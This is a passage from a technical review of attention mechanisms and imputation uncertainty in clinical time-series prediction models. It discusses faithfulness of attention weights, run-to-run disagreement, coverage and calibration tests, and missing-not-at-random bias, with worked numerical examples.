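These findings are compatible with the weaker results for raw attention. Gradients also improved attention in the text and image models that Liu, Li and colleagues tested. But neither Yeo and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues compared raw and gradient-weighted attention on the same model, so the size of the improvement in clinical models is unknown.

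Multiplying by a gradient also makes the score a worse guide to reliability. If the outdated pH of 7.10 in the first section's example was driving the predicted risk, a faithful method should give it a high score. In DATA-GRU, each weight contains information about imputation variance, and the gradient would mix this with information about how much the prediction depends on that weight.

### Training the same model again

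Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of one recurrent attention model from different random starting points to predict death and sort patients into groups by severity. The attention weights for individual patients differed significantly across versions, which did not consistently focus on the same variables at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions based on patient data recorded over time.

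An earlier study, *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020), found similar disagreement with much simpler data. The researchers predicted diabetes from 127 variables in the records of 33,065 people in a Korean health survey. They trained each model ten times on overlapping parts of the data and correlated the average weights from each pair of runs. For two ordinary attention models, the average correlations were 0.01 and 0.10, so a variable with a large weight in one run was hardly more likely to have one in another. Both models still predicted diabetes very well, with AUCs of 0.948 and 0.968.

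Runs of two versions with uncertainty-aware attention agreed much better, with average correlations of 0.99 and 0.66. But their weights were nearly equal for most variables. Kim and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squared weights, which would give 0.008 if all 127 were equal, and both versions scored 0.01. The amount of walking had an average weight of 0.050 in both. If the other variables shared the rest equally, the sum would be 0.0097, so the high correlations may mostly reflect agreement about walking. Unlike Heo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used a training penalty that pulls the average attention scores toward zero, which also makes the weights more equal. Such a penalty can make runs agree even if the weights are a poor guide to the data.

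Kim and colleagues deliberately included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. It differed between people with and without diabetes by 1.2 standard deviations, but it was not among the six most heavily weighted variables in any of the four models. The way they coded missing values may partly explain this. They scaled the measured values to between 0 and 1 but entered 99,999 for every missing one, and only six variables had no missing values. In a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, a weight of 0.01 on a missing value would add about 1,000 to the sum, while all the measured values together could add at most 1. Training would then strongly favor small weights for variables with missing values, however relevant those variables were.

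### Can every version be right about itself?

Yadav and Subbian's findings across a thousand versions are compatible with the stroke study. Feng and colleagues asked whether a model's weights identified the features that model used, while Yadav and Subbian asked whether separately trained models had the same weights. The weights could identify the features used in every version and still differ between versions.

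Suppose lactate and blood acidity usually rise together, and two models calculate a risk score by adding them with different weights that have the same total. For a patient whose standardised values are both 2, both models give the same score.

| | Weight on lactate | Weight on acidity | Score with both measured | Score with lactate filled in as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
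| Model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Each set of weights is faithful to its own model. Setting lactate to 0 lowers model A's score by 1.8 and model B's by only 0.2, as the weights imply. If the two variables match in nearly all patients, the models will also be about equally accurate.

The disagreement undermines claims about the data. A researcher who trained only model A might report that lactate matters more than acidity for survival, and one who trained only model B might report the opposite. Neither could defend the claim, because both models fit the records equally well. The weights don't show reliability either, because the lactate value has the same error whichever model uses it. A low weight on lactate in model B means only that training happened to settle on acidity.

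The last column shows that two models with the same overall accuracy can respond very differently to the same imputation error, so the choice of model can still matter to a patient. If nobody measured lactate and the software filled in the average, model A would miss most of the risk and model B would not.

Attention weights can also differ between models that make exactly the same predictions. Imagine a model C with the same attention weights as model B, but with later layers that multiply lactate by 9 and divide acidity by 9. It would give every patient the same score as model A. Model C's weights would be a misleading guide to its behaviour, since it relies mainly on lactate.

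A removal test on each version would help distinguish these cases. If removing lactate had a larger effect in versions that gave it more weight, the weights would be faithful and the models would differ. If the effect stayed the same while the weight varied, some of the weights would be misleading. Yadav and Subbian treat the inconsistency itself as a challenge to faithfulness, but inconsistency alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

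### Putting a margin of error on importance

One response to the disagreement is to report it, as *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series* (2020) does by measuring how much importance scores differ across separately trained networks. In the example above, this would show that lactate's importance depends on which model someone happened to train.

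Monte Carlo ExtremalMask, from Yadav and Subbian, randomly switches off parts of a network and records how much the importance scores change. The samples stay close to one trained solution, so they might miss other models that training could have produced. Sampling also made the importance maps inconsistent, so Yadav and Subbian added training penalties to make them converge. A narrow spread in the scores may therefore partly reflect those penalties.

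Gradient methods, the usual standard of comparison for attention, also have problems. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 explanation methods, including RETAIN's attention, to a task from the HiRID intensive-care database, predicting every five minutes whether a patient's circulation would fail within 12 hours. For two patients already in circulatory failure, the explanations from gradient and removal methods changed substantially from one prediction to the next, although the patients' condition had probably changed little.

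They argue for learned masks, which search for the important inputs while keeping importance smooth over time. But a smooth map may not be faithful, because the gradient maps concentrated on the latest measurements, and if the model also relied mostly on those, a faithful map would have to change whenever new measurements arrived. In Yeo and colleagues' tests with nearest-measurement replacement, the learned-mask method DynaMask scored below integrated gradients on all five models. ExtremalMask, the method behind the Monte Carlo version, did no better than a random ranking, although Yeo and colleagues suspect that the way they adapted it to sparse records caused this.

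### How clinicians respond to attention maps

Clinicians' reactions to attention have been mildly positive, as in the uncertainty-aware attention study. *Facilitating the Development of Deep Learning Models with Visual Analytics* describes an interactive display for health records, built around a recurrent network with attention. Its developers concluded from experiments and interviews that it could help with interpretation, but acknowledged that attention can't explain every situation.

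Reviewers were more critical of a rehabilitation model for people with rare diseases. *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* reports that they gave its attention maps moderate scores for clinical relevance and usefulness. One map covered 12 weeks of treatment for a patient with a muscle disease. Its largest weights moved from vital signs in the early weeks to tests of physical function as the patient recovered, which makes clinical sense. But reviewers noted that the maps sometimes emphasised unexpected features without a clear medical reason, and did not consistently offer enough depth to change the reviewers' reasoning substantially.

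When an attention map highlights an unexpected feature, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may have learned something odd. Clinicians can't tell which by looking at the map. They also can't tell by looking whether a map that makes sense is faithful to the model. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, describe a model of anaesthetic depth that gave slow brain waves more weight when anaesthesia was deeper, as known physiology would suggest. They consider this informative but warn against treating attention weights as importance scores.

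The wording of an explanation can matter as much as the method behind it. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write two sets of explanations, one from integrated gradients and one from their own method, which groups measurements into clinical patterns. Four clinicians generally preferred the set based on clinical patterns for its reasoning and usefulness, but rated the two sets about equally faithful. Yeo and colleagues caution that a language model can write a fluent explanation from almost any input, so an explanation that reads well may not reflect what the prediction model did.

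Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia that compared how AI predictions with and without explanations affected patients. A smaller experiment could test whether doctors can use attention weights as a warning about imputed values. Researchers could give doctors records in which some imputed values were badly wrong, show the attention weights to half the doctors, and count how many wrong values each group questioned.

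## How can the reliability of an imputed value be checked directly?

Researchers can check an imputation method by removing a measured result, such as a lactate, from the record, letting the method fill the gap, and comparing the estimate with the measured value. If the method also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, they can check whether the most uncertain estimates have the largest errors. This test measures reliability without using attention weights. Its main weakness is that it can only use results from patients whom somebody decided to test.

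### Choosing what to hide

Mehdizavareh and colleagues hid one result for each of 13 laboratory tests in each of 8,267 MIMIC-III admissions, and scaled the errors by range to make them comparable across tests. Their model's error was 0.193, compared with 0.243 for a straight line between the neighbouring results and 0.300 for filling in an average. On eICU, which they hadn't used for training, the errors were 0.204, 0.237 and 0.306 respectively.

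The straight line did well partly because it used the next result as well as the previous one, but a model that predicts death at hour 10 can't use a lactate result from hour 14. When Mehdizavareh and colleagues used two weeks of eICU results to predict the third week's, their model had an error of 0.297, not much lower than the 0.320 from carrying the last value forward. To learn how reliable imputed values will be at the bedside, researchers should hide everything recorded after the moment of prediction.

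The result of hiding a known value and estimating it also depends on which other values stay in the record. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* describes AID-MAE, a transformer that its developers tested by hiding one value at a time. Its estimates explained 99% of the variation in base excess, 94% in sodium, 59% in potassium and 46% in magnesium. Laboratories calculate base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance, from the pH and carbon dioxide in the same sample, so AID-MAE could almost recompute it. If a doctor orders no blood gas, all three results are missing and the estimate will probably be much worse. A fair test for that patient would hide the whole blood gas panel.

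### Coverage and calibration

Researchers can check the stated uncertainties, which may be wrong even when the average error is small, by turning each one into an interval and counting how many hidden values fall inside. Suppose a method estimates a lactate of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If its errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval is 2.6 ± 1.645 × 0.4, or about 1.9 to 3.3. If researchers hide 1,000 lactates and build such an interval for each, about 900 should fall inside. The share that falls inside is called the coverage, and the method is calibrated if the coverage matches the stated level, here 90%.

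If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the intervals are half as wide as they should be and will contain only about 590 of the 1,000 results. The method could still rank its estimates perfectly from most to least reliable, because doubling every stated uncertainty would fix the coverage without changing the order. A strong rank correlation between uncertainty and error therefore doesn't show that the stated uncertainties are calibrated.

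The reverse can happen too. In the next example, half of 1,000 patients had a lactate test in the past hour and half haven't had one for a day. The method on the right gives everyone the same interval.

| Patients | Standard deviation of errors | Separate intervals | Coverage | Same interval for all | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, tested in the past hour | 0.2 | ±0.33 | 90% | ±1.28 | 100% |
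| 500, not tested for a day | 1.0 | ±1.64 | 90% | ±1.28 | 80% |

Both methods have 90% coverage overall, but a doctor can't use the second to decide which lactate test to repeat. Researchers should therefore report coverage separately for each variable and for different times since the last measurement, and report how well the uncertainty estimates rank the imputed values by error.

This kind of check can also reveal a faulty uncertainty formula. In the earlier CDNet example, with two bell curves two standard deviations apart, a 90% interval built from the score of 0.1 would contain only about 6% of the true values.

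### Leaving doubtful estimates out

*Impute With Confidence* tests whether more uncertain estimates tend to have larger errors, and whether a prediction model performs better when the most uncertain estimates are left out. The researchers ran each of two transformer imputation models 16 times on each record, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the standard deviation of the 16 estimates as the measure of uncertainty.

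The researchers used the first 24 hours of 49,523 stays in MIMIC-IV, 113,381 in eICU and 12,859 in HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database. The models filled in the six vital signs that staff record most often: heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, and systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. The researchers excluded patients with a gap of more than 12 hours in any time-varying variable. Their results therefore concern much easier cases than imputing a lactate value when nobody has measured lactate for a day.

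They hid values in five patterns and aimed for 30% missing in each:

- single values at random
- values whose chance of being missing depended on other vital signs that stayed visible
- values whose chance of being missing depended partly on other vital signs that were also hidden
- all six vital signs at random hours
- all six vital signs for several hours in a row, as when staff disconnect the sensors to take a patient for a procedure.

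They set ten thresholds. The first admitted the most certain tenth of the hidden values, the second the most certain fifth, and the last all of them. The average error generally rose with the threshold across the databases, models and patterns. In one case, it differed by 0.3 standard deviations between thresholds. These averages understate the error of the most doubtful estimates, because each includes all the more certain ones. If the average error is 0.20 for the most certain 90% of values and 0.25 for all of them, the least certain tenth must have an average error of 0.70.

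This is good evidence that the uncertainty contains information about error, but the thresholds pooled all six vital signs. Mean blood pressure is easy to estimate when the systolic and diastolic pressures are available, while no other vital sign is as closely related to respiratory rate. Some of the trend could therefore reflect differences between vital signs. A doctor deciding which of two respiratory rates to trust needs the result for respiratory rate alone.

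The researchers also did not report coverage, so the uncertainty estimates could be too large or too small even if they rank the imputed values correctly. The 16 runs come from one trained network, so they may agree closely on a wrong value.

For the second test, they filled the real gaps in each record only where the uncertainty was below a threshold and left the rest blank. A boosted-tree model then predicted death from these records, each patient's missingness mask, and running summaries of each vital sign, so its inputs still showed when a withheld value was missing.

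With an imputation model trained on long gaps in eICU, predictions were best at the 60% threshold, and worse with no imputation or full imputation. In one HiRID experiment, the best threshold was 20%. There were 30 combinations of database, model and pattern, each with 11 levels of imputation including none, and the researchers acknowledge that not all the others gave such a clear answer. With so many comparisons, and with published curves that come from the validation data, some of the apparent best thresholds could be due to chance. It would be more convincing to choose the threshold on the validation data and then measure the gain on the half of the patients set aside for testing.

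The researchers set the 60% threshold using the hidden values, so the software may not have filled 60% of the real gaps. If real gaps tend to be longer or harder to fill, a smaller share would pass.

### Forerunners and confidence regions

Earlier methods estimated uncertainty but tested it less directly. Mulyadi and colleagues hid 10% of the measured values in PhysioNet records and compared their network, V-RIN, with and without its uncertainty component. The average error was 0.290 with the component and 0.294 without it, each with a reported spread of 0.008. At most, this shows that using the uncertainty slightly improved the estimates, not that the uncertainty matched the errors in those estimates.

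Qian, Ibrahim and Dobson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Attention Recurrent Neural Network for Heterogeneous Time Series Imputation*, replaced some of a network's fixed parameters with random draws, so that repeated runs give different estimates. With 10% of PhysioNet values hidden, this made almost no difference to the error (0.2415, compared with 0.2412 for the fixed version). They illustrate the method, DEARI, with an interval for systolic blood pressure that narrows near each measurement. This is sensible, but a rule that simply widened the interval with time from the nearest measurement would look much the same. Checking whether the width is right requires counting how many hidden values fall inside the interval.

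More recent work provides a mathematical guarantee of coverage, although under strong assumptions. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible series of values remains. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers for Imputation*, generate many such series for the same gaps and average them to get the estimate $\hat{x}$. The confidence region contains every series close enough to that average:

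$$\{x : \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le D\}$$

For a 90% region, *D* is the distance that 90% of the generated series fall within. Ye and Chen prove that the coverage approaches the stated level as the number of training series *n* grows. Their bound on the gap between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes about four times as many training series.

The proof assumes that the data come from a Gaussian process and that values are missing completely at random. The method also trains on complete series, which hospitals rarely have. Its clinical use is further limited because one distance covers all the missing values together. If a patient's lactate values are missing at hours 10 and 40, and the first is much easier to estimate, the region still allows equally large errors for both. The same generated series could provide a separate interval for each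 hour, which would be more useful to a doctor.

### Confident and wrong

An imputation method can pass a hidden-value test and still fail on patients whose values are actually missing. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, doctors measured lactate in 400 of 1,000 patients and skipped it in the other 600, who looked well. Suppose a better method than mean imputation estimates the missing values from vital signs. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, and its 90% interval of ±0.82 correctly reflects this. But it learned from the tested patients, and it overestimates lactate in the untested ones.

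| Patients | Average estimate | Average true lactate | True value inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, tested | 3.0 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 600, not tested | 2.4 | 1.2 | 23% |

Researchers who hid the measured lactates would find that the intervals contained 90% of them and conclude that the method was calibrated. Across all 1,000 patients, however, the intervals would contain the true value only about half the time. Hiding more of the measured results wouldn't reveal the problem, because the check would still leave out the patients whose lactate was never measured.

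The values in this example are missing not at random, because doctors noticed signs of good health that the record doesn't contain. If it did, researchers could focus on measured lactates from patients who resembled the untested ones and would have some chance of detecting the bias.

*Impute With Confidence* includes a pattern that it labels missing not at random, but this pattern is milder than the lactate example. The chance that a blood pressure was hidden depended on other vital signs, some of which were also hidden, and not on the blood pressure itself. A method that does well on this pattern may still fail when doctors skip a test because they expect a normal result.

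Mehdizavareh and colleagues trained their model on synthetic records in which the results and the pattern of testing are linked. When they generated the two separately, the error on MIMIC-III rose from 0.193 to 0.238, so the pattern of testing seems to help estimate the results. But during training they, like everyone else, could compare estimates with real values only where a measurement existed, so training couldn't directly correct a bias in the estimates for patients who were never tested.

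The most direct check is to measure some of the missing values. If the constructed hospital ran an extra lactate test on 100 randomly chosen patients whose doctors hadn't ordered one, about 23 results would fall inside their intervals instead of the expected 90. Where extra tests aren't possible, a modeller can lower every imputed lactate by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 to see how much a bias of each size would affect the predictions, though this doesn't reveal the true bias.

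### Applying the test to attention weights

Researchers could use the same hidden values to test whether a low attention weight indicates an unreliable estimate. They would mark each hidden lactate as missing in the mask, run the full model on the imputed record, and compare the weight on that lactate with the error in its estimate. If low weights do indicate unreliable estimates, they should accompany large errors.

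They need to make this comparison separately for each variable. Pooling the variables can reverse the result, as in this example:

| Variable | Error | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.10 |

Within variable A, the value with the larger weight has the larger error, and the same is true within variable B. The correlation between weight and error across all four values is −0.90, but it is negative only because the model gives A more weight overall and A is easier to impute. Anyone who chose to repeat the measurement of B with the lower weight would therefore repeat the more accurate one.

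Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it could easily occur in clinical data. Suppose B is lactate. A model may attend more to high lactate values because they help predict death, and those values may also be harder to estimate because they are rare. Larger weights would then accompany larger errors among lactate values. But if the model also gave lactate much less weight than an easily imputed variable such as heart rate, larger weights would appear to accompany smaller errors when the two variables were pooled.

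A test on real data would need hundreds of hidden values per variable, because two points always lie on a straight line and so can't show how strong a correlation is. Researchers could calculate a rank correlation for each variable and average the results. They should group the values by patient when calculating margins of error, because one unusual patient could contribute many of the values.

They should then repeat the test on several separately trained versions of the model. Yadav and Subbian's thousand versions gave significantly different weights for the same patients, so a good result from one version might not hold for another. If the correlation for lactate were −0.4 in one version and +0.2 in another, a hospital couldn't rely on low weights as a warning without testing its own copy.

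Finally, the weight should predict error better than simpler signals do. An old lactate is likely to be less reliable, so a weight that only falls with age gives a doctor no information beyond the time of the last test. Researchers could compare lactates of the same age and check whether the weight still predicts the error. Where a model computes its weights from imputation variance, as DATA-GRU does, they should also check whether the weight predicts errors better than the variance alone.

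None of the studies discussed so far reports this test. Chatzis and Papadoulas came closest when they compared signals from an attention layer with imputation errors on hidden values. But none of those signals was the weight that a prediction model gave to an imputed value, and the ranking pooled all the variables. Groups that have already hidden values to test their imputation, such as Jun and colleagues, could run the test by also saving the attention weights.

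### Attending only to measured values

Some models avoid this question by keeping missing values out of the attention step. AID-MAE makes a token for each measured value and its time, and discards the empty cells. During pretraining, it hides some of the measured values, usually 25%, and learns to reconstruct only those from the rest.

*Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* reports that its autoencoder predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees and 0.864 for DuETT, which fills gaps with zeros and marks them. In PhysioNet records, the AUCs were 0.782, 0.769 and 0.777, in the same order. The gains are modest, but they show that a model can predict well without imputed values.

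When the developers filled the gaps in the PhysioNet records by regression before pretraining AID-MAE, its AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.739 for death and from 0.773 to 0.758 for acute kidney injury. Inaccurate estimates may explain part of these drops. But filling the gaps also seems to have removed the record of which values staff had measured, and it made the model learn to reconstruct estimates as if they were real results. A version with both imputed values and a missingness mask would have been a fairer comparison.

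*Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in patients with lung and kidney cancer. One transformer left missing values out of attention, and the other replaced them with a meaningless placeholder number. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: survivors classified correctly and non-survivors classified correctly. The last two columns show the results after the researchers removed all tumour stage information at test time.

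| Patients and data | Left out | Placeholder | Left out, no stage | Placeholder, no stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, clinical only | 61.6% | 66.0% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Lung, clinical, images and genes | 68.3% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Kidney, clinical only | 81.3% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 58.3% |
| Kidney, clinical, images and genes | 81.2% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

Leaving values out was better in six of the eight comparisons, although many of the differences are within the reported spreads. It also did better when Mendes and colleagues randomly removed increasing amounts of the kidney patients' clinical data. The clearest exception was lung cancer with clinical data alone, where the placeholder led by 4.4 points. The researchers suggest that the model was using the pattern of missing values as a predictor. That would also explain why the lead disappeared when they removed tumour stage for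 everyone, since a missing stage could no longer distinguish one patient from another.

In their attention maps for one lung cancer patient, the model with placeholders gave high attention to tumour stage, even though the stage was missing. The other model couldn't attend to it and put more weight on images of the patient's tissue. Both predicted the outcome correctly. The high attention can't have meant that the model had a reliable estimate of the stage, because the placeholder wasn't an estimate.

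When the model in *SMART* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2024) computes attention between two times for the same variable, it adds 2 to the score if staff measured the variable at both times, 1 if at only one, and 0 if at neither. A measured lactate therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a missing one if their learned scores are equal, but the model can still attend to the missing one if its learned score is high enough. The adjustment doesn't depend on how long ago staff last measured the variable, so it separates missing values from measured ones without reflecting how accurately the model could estimate each missing value.

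Leaving missing values out has drawbacks. A model given no imputed lactate value has no attention weight for it and gives a doctor no estimate of it. The softmax weights are also harder to compare between patients, because a heart rate gets a larger weight when other values are missing, even though it is no more reliable.

A measured value can also be out of date. AID-MAE's daily inputs include each laboratory test's most recent result from before that day, along with how old that result is. A lactate of 4.1 from the previous evening counts as measured, so the model can attend to it even if the patient's lactate has since returned to normal.

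The pattern of testing still affects the predictions, since a model can learn from which tokens are present. The AID-MAE paper states that the model handles informative missingness only implicitly, and it leaves explicit modelling of values missing not at random to future work. A change in testing, such as the lactate shortage described earlier, could therefore mislead the model.
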